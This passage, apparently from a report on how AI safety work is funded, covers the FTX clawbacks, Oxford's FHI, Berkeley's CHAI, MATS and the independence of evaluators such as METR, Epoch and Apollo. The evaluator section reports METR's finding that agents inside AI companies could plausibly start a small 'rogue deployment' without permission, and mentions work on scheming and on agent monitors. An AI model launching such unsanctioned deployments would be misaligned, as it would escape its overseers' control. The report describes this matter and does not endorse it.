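Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the money for the settlement, mostly as an advance on later gifts. Tallinn would pay half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million, so SFF would have to recommend a total of $2.58 million before full grants resumed. If the arrangement still applied in 2025, Lightcone received only about $655,000 of the $1.31 million recommended that year.

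Lightcone's yearly spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who co-founded Ripple, each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023. In 2024 the staff worked for about half their normal pay for several months, and Habryka took no salary.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, had received more than Lightcone and ARC combined. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments and any contracts. Even before it is sued, a charity in this position has to pay lawyers and cannot safely treat the money as its own.

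### The shares in Anthropic

Some of the money the estate recovered for creditors came from FTX's stake in Anthropic, an AI company. FTX had bought 13.5% of Anthropic for $500 million in late 2021, though the percentage fell as Anthropic issued more shares. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought $500 million of the shares, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had started his career, bought $100 million. The estate sold the rest about two months later for $452 million, Patrick reported in *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*.

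The shares sold for $1.34 billion in total, about 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The proceeds helped the estate promise customers all the money they had lost, as Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) noted, though customers missed most of the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. The settlements with Effective Ventures, the Silicon Valley foundation, Lightcone and ARC came to at most $38 million, less than 3% of what the shares brought in. Clawing back this money made little difference to FTX's customers and took up years of some charities' time.

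Just before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the same shares were worth about $35 billion, 26 times what the estate had received for them. Bankman-Fried has criticised the sale, but the administrators' job was to repay customers, and keeping the shares would have risked those customers' money on one young company.

### Did practice change?

Many people concluded that charities should keep larger reserves. ARC's experience supports this, because it had not spent its grant and so could return it. But a charity would need to leave up to two years of a donor's gifts unspent to be safe from clawback, and few donors want their money to sit idle that long. Ordinary reserves help more when a donor stops giving. METR had reserves to cover about eight months of costs at the end of 2024. Lightcone had about $200,000 at around the same time and expected to need $3 million over the next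 12 months, so its money would have lasted less than a month.

Charities could also check their donors more carefully. The Future Fund's staff examined each proposed grant for harm and conflicts of interest, but the main danger came from FTX, the company funding the grants. A small charity had little chance of finding the fraud, which FTX's professional investors had also missed. A more realistic check would be to ask whether a company offering a large gift has had a proper audit, and to wait before spending the money if it hasn't.

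The newer grant rounds mainly guard against broken promises. Their rules would not protect a charity that had already received and spent stolen money.

Manifund, which has continued the Future Fund's experiment with regranting, was still in a dispute with the FTX estate over $1.5 million when it hired Caroline Ellison in September 2026 (Piancey, 2026, *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*). Ellison had run Alameda Research and served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. Manifund's chief executive had wondered beforehand whether the hire might "blow up quite badly", and *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) reports that it did. The reaction suggests that people in the field still care a good deal about ties to FTX, but it is weak evidence about how they vet donors, because Ellison was an employee, not a donor.

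The field's reliance on a few fortunes has changed least. One couple still supplies more than half of its money, and much of the new giving depends on the price of AI companies' shares. Habryka argued in 2024 that the people who benefit from Lightcone's work should pay for more of it. Lightcone's campus earned $3.2 million from clients in 2025, up from about $1.8 million the year before, but most safety groups have no campus to rent out.

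A fall in those prices could stop future gifts as suddenly as FTX's collapse did. It would not by itself let anyone claw back past gifts, because the donor would have to be bankrupt. If an individual gave honestly and later went bankrupt, the 1998 law would apply, so charities that had spent the money would be safer than Lightcone was.

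## University centres: Oxford, Berkeley and Stanford

A safety group inside a university has some protection that Lightcone lacked when FTX failed, because the university has its own lawyers and accountants and will still exist if a donor goes bankrupt. The university also lends its name, employs the staff, admits the students and handles the administration, but the group usually has to raise its own money, and outside donors pay most of the cost.

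Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, already had about $2.1 million in research funding when he planned a safety centre in 2016, but most of it was for other uses. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, he did not intend to announce a centre without substantial new funding.

Money that seems to come from a university may have come from a donor. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford got about 60% of its funding up to 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). The school is part of the university, but its money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million.

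### How much of a grant reaches the research

Universities usually state overhead as a percentage of direct costs, meaning the cost of the research itself. To find what remains for research, divide the grant by one plus the overhead rate. For a grant of $1 million, the division works out like this:

| Overhead rate | Left for research | Kept by the university | University's share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
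| 10% of direct costs | $909,091 | $90,909 | 9.1% |
| 55% of direct costs | $645,161 | $354,839 | 35.5% |

If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, the first grant pays for about nine years of student research and the second for a little over six. For $1 million to reach the research, a donor would have to give $1.1 million at the lower rate and $1.55 million at the higher one.

Overhead rates of around 55% are common on US government grants to large research universities, while private foundations often insist on 10% or 15%. American universities also tend not to charge overhead on expensive equipment, which matters for AI research. If $200,000 of a $1 million grant went on computer servers, a 55% charge on the other direct costs would leave about $716,000 for research, including the servers.

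Part of the higher charge covers things an independent charity must pay for from its own budget, such as offices, accountants and someone to run the payroll. A donor comparing the two should count those costs for both.

### Oxford: a grant that the institute could not spend

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough money for three years. He wanted a few people to work full-time on large questions about humanity's future, including how it might end. At first he had only three salaried researchers, and they took on some projects mainly for the income. The European Union funded work on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid the researchers to study whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same models of catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers, thought this work useful but not a natural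 fit.

These were the main donors that Sandberg listed, apart from the EU project:

| Donor | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2014 | £2.5m |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

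FHI's income rose after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI. The 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was about three times the combined total from the first three donors in the table. It was also the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. FHI grew to about 40 staff, started a two-year programme for young researchers and paid for doctoral scholarships.

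But FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Sandberg blamed the faculty, which had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then stopped it altogether. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. FHI's staff turned the work of reading and writing that many emails into a unit, which they called "the Oxford".

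The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, described a more serious delay. In 2020 an FHI researcher, Jan Kulveit, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend it to the whole world. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

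The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, though it later allowed occasional exceptions. Researchers left as their contracts ended. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, moved out of the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

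#### Two explanations for the closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation". The university's public explanation was vaguer. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes another statement that calls the decision difficult and thanks the researchers but gives no reason. Bostrom said the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

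That reason is compatible with many of the complaints from FHI's staff. According to Ough, the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. A small philosophy department would have struggled to administer it even with goodwill on both sides.

There was little goodwill between FHI and the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that during his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty to pay the bill for a visitor's SIM card they had forgotten to cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he had put his own research ahead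 of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Sandberg also accepted some of the blame, saying FHI had put too little effort into university politics.

A scandal then weakened the institute further. In January 2023 Bostrom published an email from 1996 in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, along with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom said the university also told him that the email had not contributed to the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot explain it, but the suspension left FHI without its director for months when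 it badly needed someone to negotiate.

The Global Priorities Institute, another young research centre in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough described it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests that the faculty could tolerate this kind of institute, and that FHI's size and habits caused much of the trouble.

Open Philanthropy had little influence over the dispute despite its funding. At FHI's request, it argued to the head of the university that the institute should have more autonomy, but FHI's staff told Ough that this was badly received. The staff also considered leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics faculty. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans worked out. Bostrom later wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

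### Berkeley: a professor's centre with a charity beside it

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell started at Berkeley in 2016, had a more secure position within its university. Russell was already a senior professor of computer science and had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar rank it knew of.

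In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. It hoped a well-funded group at a major university would make AI safety an accepted part of computer science, which would make it easier for researchers to take up the subject. It also wanted Russell to be able to promise recruits several years of support. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait months for the result of a very competitive process.

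The grant may have been an odd size because of overhead, since a charge of 10% of the total would leave almost exactly $5 million. Open Philanthropy did not explain the figure.

Russell thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy privately estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It renewed its support with a larger grant in January 2021, which suggests it liked the results. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year.

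#### Buying what the university was slow to provide

Open Philanthropy also paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity outside the university, to help CHAI. BERI was set up in early 2017 to provide university researchers with services that their own institutions supplied slowly or not at all. When CHAI held its first workshop outside normal working hours, Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also found a web developer to maintain CHAI's site, which had been taking up an incoming doctoral student's time. The developer often made requested changes the same day.

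In its grant proposal, BERI (2017) offered to hire machine learning engineers, illustrators and people to format papers. An engineer could turn a theoretical algorithm into working software, a job that does little for the career of a young academic who needs publications. BERI planned to try people out for about two months before giving them longer contracts, which a university would find hard to do.

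BERI's main attraction was speed, but this flexibility was expensive. Open Philanthropy gave BERI the $403,890 it had asked for to cover a year and a half. The budget set aside $241,400 for contractors working with CHAI and $162,490 for BERI's core operations, so running costs came to 67% of the money for contractors, compared with the 55% overhead in the earlier example. However, BERI was new and expected the same core staff to serve other research groups as it grew.

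BERI's role at CHAI grew over the next few years. In 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 for BERI's work with the centre, including a year's support for machine learning researchers BERI had hired. According to Good Ventures, another $1,126,160 paid for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it. Open Philanthropy later recommended $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. With the 2017 grant, these come to about $2.7 million, compared with $17.5 million in the two grants to the university.

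Most of BERI's funding came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, more than $1.6 million from his Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It had also opened its services to other universities. Successful applicants get help that Open Philanthropy said would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

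FHI's director of research, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, hoped in 2017 that Oxford would benefit from BERI too. But an outside charity can only work around a university's rules on purchasing and temporary staff, and cannot appoint a professor, admit a doctoral student or lift a hiring freeze.

### Stanford: a student project that left

MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, relied much less on its university. According to Coefficient Giving, it began with students in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) who thought software engineers should have a summer programme to prepare them for AI safety work.

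Coefficient's first $250,000, in 2019, probably funded SERI's general activities. In January 2021 Coefficient added $1.5 million over two years for student education, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction", planned to spend the money on fellowships, research, speakers and career support. The first grants for MATS by name came in November 2021 and went to BERI rather than Stanford.

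| Open Philanthropy's support for MATS | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First cohort | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | $1,008,127 |
| Next grant | Third cohort | $2,047,268 |
| June 2024 | Sixth and seventh programmes | $3,382,029 |

The first MATS cohort had no permanent full-time staff and five fellows, so the initial grants came to $39,000 per fellow for a two-month programme. Open Philanthropy was giving ten times as much by the third cohort. Its June 2024 grant, listed as *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, went directly to MATS, which had by then become an independent charity. MATS also received $1.5 million from BERI that year and $450,000 the next, probably money that BERI had been holding for it.

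Cash gifts to MATS rose from about $6.2 million in 2024 to $20.9 million in 2025. After Coefficient and Good Ventures, the largest sources in 2025 were BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $289,000. These figures are only a rough guide to what MATS spends, because they show income and some of the 2025 money may be for later years.

When MATS was raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that each additional fellow cost $40,800. He wanted to expand the summer and winter programmes from 100 fellows to 120 each, and to add an autumn one. At that rate, three programmes of 120 fellows would cost about $14.7 million a year. The true budget would be higher, because the cost per additional fellow probably leaves out most of the permanent staff, and Kidd also wanted to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

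The cost per fellow may have risen since then. On the winter 2027 programme, 12 weeks of stipend and computing for a technical fellow come to up to about $60,000, depending on how much computing the fellow uses. Housing, meals and travel are extra.

About 80% of the people who took part in MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety, according to Kidd, and about 10% have founded organisations or teams. One of these founders, Apollo Research's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, said Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. The 80% figure is harder to interpret because MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of those it picks would probably have found work in the field without it.

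Stanford initially gave the founders of MATS a student community, interested academics and a respected name. MATS did not need Stanford to award degrees or employ researchers permanently, so it could leave without losing anything essential. Leaving would be much harder for CHAI, whose doctoral students need a university to award their degrees.

### Money for academics now

Academics can seek safety funding from several sources without setting up a centre. Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for its $10 million AI safety programme, announced in February 2025. The average per project is about $370,000, enough for a professor to support a student or two for several years but too little to run an institute.

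In 2026 Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for proposals, on the science of trustworthy AI, on interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) and on safety when many AI systems interact. It ran the third with several partners, including Google DeepMind. All three had closed by August. Schmidt planned to announce decisions on the first two in the summer, but had named no winners by 1 November, according to Manifund. Michael Belinsky, who led its AI safety programme, had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Schmidt does not accept unsolicited proposals, so academics who missed these calls must wait for another.

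The US government supports university research through AI Forge, a joint programme of the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It covers interpretability, robustness and ways of keeping AI systems under control. Its second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, with initial applications due on 6 November 2026. If a university charged 55% overhead, about $968,000 of each award would remain for research. This is a lot for a single year, but a professor cannot safely admit a doctoral student on one year of funding, because the student may need five years of support.

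Coefficient Giving also supports individual laboratories. It recommended $2.6 million over three years for computing in Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, and $775,000 for a lab led by Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original researchers. Coefficient called the money for Dragan's lab a gift, and universities often take a smaller share of gifts than of research grants.

Coefficient Giving's $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians is much more ambitious. The institute will receive as much as Schmidt Sciences awarded to all 27 of its projects, and Coefficient described this as only an initial grant. Leading mathematicians already have secure posts and a choice of problems, so Tsimerman will have to interest them in the subject as well as pay them. Coefficient did not name a university host in its announcement. It approved the grant in 12 days, but if a university hosts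 the institute, the other steps may each take longer.

Student AI safety groups need far less money. Universities often give student societies rooms and some publicity, but the groups raise money elsewhere for courses, events and organisers' time. Coefficient has an open call for this kind of work and aims to decide on applications within three months. BlueDot Impact's rapid grants now cover events, community projects and travel. Some earlier support went through BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* records $400,000 in 2022 for a summer programme that matched students with mentors.

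A student could discover AI safety through a group that Coefficient supports directly or through BlueDot, train at MATS and then join a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, with most of the money coming from Coefficient. University funding could offer another route, but one source, the Future of Life Institute, has paused its doctoral fellowships and is not taking applications in autumn 2026.

### When a university is worth the trouble

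A professor with tenure, a permanent post, can keep working on an unpopular question after a donor loses interest. Russell had tenure, but most of FHI's researchers were on donor-funded contracts of only two or three years. Sandberg defended the short contracts by arguing that Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. The contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people, and it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. But with such short contracts, a hiring freeze could slowly empty the institute.

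Oxford's name helped FHI's researchers reach people outside academia. They spoke to the British parliament and the United Nations about subjects that many academics had once mocked. The name's effect is hard to separate from that of Bostrom's bestselling book, but the staff clearly valued the name, since they hesitated to leave even when the freeze was destroying the institute.

Universities also have a steady supply of able students and experts in other subjects. FHI's doctoral scholarships attracted people from law, engineering, medicine and zoology. But Sandberg said it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose field belonged to another faculty, and the rules favoured candidates with conventional academic careers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve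 the world".

Pay is a growing problem for university centres. FHI had to pay new recruits on Oxford's salary scales, however much its donors gave. Resolution and the AI companies both offer higher salaries. A university can compete for people who want tenure, students or freedom to choose their own questions, but it has much less to offer an engineer on a two-year contract.

A university therefore suits a professor's research group better than it suits a large institute that employs temporary staff and needs to hire quickly. Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term funding with few restrictions is more valuable than a very large grant. The unspent part of the £13.3 million grant supports his conclusion, although the donor placed few restrictions on it. The university imposed the restrictions that mattered, and a donor can ask about those before sending the money.

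## METR and other evaluators: who pays for outside tests of AI models

Evaluators, the organisations that test AI models, depend on the companies that build the models as well as on donors. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but an outsider needs the company's permission to test one before release or to learn how the company uses AI internally. The public benefits from these tests only if evaluators are free to publish bad results, but a company that dislikes the results can refuse access next time.

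*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies take part voluntarily and negotiate each contract in private. Evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days. They may soften what they publish to keep their access to future models. Financial auditors face similar pressure, but their audits are mandatory, follow standard terms and are backed by a regulator. Several of the paper's authors are describing a weakness in their own business, since they work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research.

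An evaluator has even more to lose by criticising a company if it also takes that company's money. METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research have each handled this conflict of interest differently.

### METR: no company money, but free access

METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text that companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and several companies keep supplying them when it isn't evaluating anything. Access to unreleased models matters even more, because METR could not buy it elsewhere.

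METR used to take gifts from AI company staff. In a 2025 fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". "At the direction of" presumably covers gifts that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

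The old limit was loose enough to let METR raise 49% of its income from the staff of companies it tested, and METR could then hardly have risked offending them. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the danger of a company's staff becoming the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it.

Even the stricter rule does not cover many people whose wealth depends on AI companies. METR thanks individuals from Jane Street, which bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. It also receives money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, was an early Anthropic investor. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund, the rule might allow the money to reach METR because the fund's managers, not the employee, would have chosen the recipient.

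METR received its first very large gift in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of major donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the group raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's share was about $17 million, roughly twice what it spent that year. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* listed about $71 million in further commitments from the previous six months. That is nearly nine times METR's 2024 spending, so turning away donations from AI company staff has not left it short of money.

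METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its list of supporters gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether METR depends heavily on any of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) applies its six levels of confidentiality to funding as well as to METR's relationships with AI companies.

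### What companies can still control

METR's most ambitious assessment so far shows how much influence a company can have without paying. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

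METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have made it very hard to shut down, but METR expected this to become more plausible within months.

The companies had no right to approve the report. This was an improvement on earlier contracts, under which METR had to submit some reports for approval. But the companies kept other powers:

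- Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise their own private information, and METR told readers about this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Each company saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response to comments.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

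Leaving out a weak and marginal claim does little harm, but avoiding comparisons does more, since a customer or regulator would want to know which company had the worst safeguards. The right to withdraw quietly is also a problem, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, did badly and left.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI is much more open about the size of the donations it receives. Its *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and nearly all of their amounts. The stated amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $1.2 million.

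Unlike METR, Epoch also does paid work for AI companies. Its list of clients and collaborators includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with investment firms and government bodies. Epoch doesn't say how much it is paid for this work. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its partners, and that it asks before each project whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

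The best-known problem with this arrangement involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The next month, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Epoch, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding in a new version of its paper around the time of the o3 demonstration.

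In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained on LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing that OpenAI was funding it. The post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that contributors should be able to find out before they agree to the work whether it might help make AI more capable. It also emerged that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. A company with the solutions could train a model on them or use them to choose between versions. Epoch had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not use them for training.

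Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership sooner. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly and asked before the November announcement, but received permission only shortly before the o3 demonstration. However, the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

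Besiroglu had also pointed to a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch check OpenAI's results. Epoch later said that it was still finalising this set, which would contain 50 of the 300 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Fifty problems are a fairly weak check. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would get 12 or 13 right on average, but could easily get three more or fewer by chance. So only a large gap between its scores on these 50 and on the other 250 would suggest that access to the solutions had helped.

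Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It kept working for OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems for the FrontierMath benchmark and, in 2026, an audit of its data. Other funders have since paid for parts of the benchmark. Coefficient gave $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot version made up of unsolved problems.

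Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that the gains would give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch profits when AI shares rise while publishing results that can affect opinions of AI companies.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their users did not intend. It started as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, and in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its research and evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside firm's valuation.

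Apollo Research says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and has worked with the company to study ways to train models not to scheme. Apollo didn't say who pays for evaluations, or how much, when it announced its new organisational form. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators in general rely on both philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Apollo still expects donations to cover part of its research and governance work.

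Apollo is also building software that monitors AI coding agents, and wants leading developers or users of these agents as its first customers. Some of them may be companies whose models it evaluates. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between auditing and other services, and Apollo has put its product work in a separate team. The standard cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

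The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round. Macroscopic, which also holds shares in Anthropic, invested too. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserves some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first of these seats. They make up one of three seats now and would make up two of six if the board grew to that size, so the other directors have a majority either way.

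Financial auditors have a rule of thumb that no client should supply more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for evaluators to follow this rule if they rely on those companies' fees. METR has carried out pilot assessments with five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon). An evaluator funded only by those five would get 20% of its fees from each on average, so losing one client would hurt its finances. Apollo's software could reduce this dependence if Apollo sells it to enough other businesses.

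### The critics' case

METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. It now has 12 members. In an open letter, the forum argued that evaluators working inside AI companies should be "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that most of the forum's own members are meaningfully independent.

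Part of his argument is that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that start and support the evaluators. Even if the evaluators take no money from AI companies, they share wealthy backers with them. The Next Web made a related point in September 2026 about Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face breach. Redwood gets much of its money from Coefficient, whose chief executive tied the expected wave of new donations to the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Funding for outside evaluation therefore increasingly depends on the value of the companies being evaluated.

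People also move between these organisations. Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley has been a policy adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown think tank that has EA funding, and head of the AI programme at Longview. Hedley also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which has EA funding too. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator in the forum.

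Bak-Coleman thinks an evaluator's independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust it, whatever the evaluator believes about itself. He takes this test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Under the policy, METR is supposed to list every potential conflict among the staff working on a risk assessment and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

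He then imagines the same arrangement in the oil industry. If the investors behind BP and Shell funded a charity that funded an evaluator of both companies, few people would think the charity had made the evaluator independent. He expects some to reply that some billionaires have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the problem is the structure, however honest the people are, and that oversight also needs the public's trust.

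*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concentrates on power and personal ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges objected that METR was too small for the job and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

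The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, whereas a bank cannot require this of its regulator.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues from a safety perspective that evaluations reduce risk only if someone stops companies from building or releasing systems that turn out to be dangerous. Evaluators without the power to do this may mostly help companies look responsible.

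### How the evaluators answer

METR's policy is to remove conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold all her shares in the company to reduce any real or apparent conflict. She also disclosed that she signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left, though lawyers later advised that it probably could not be enforced. The forum's first standard likewise requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

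METR said in an earlier clarification that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. This answers the charge that METR exaggerates its powers, but companies can still describe its role in grander terms, as Amodei did with his comparison to bank supervisors.

The published findings are stronger evidence of independence:

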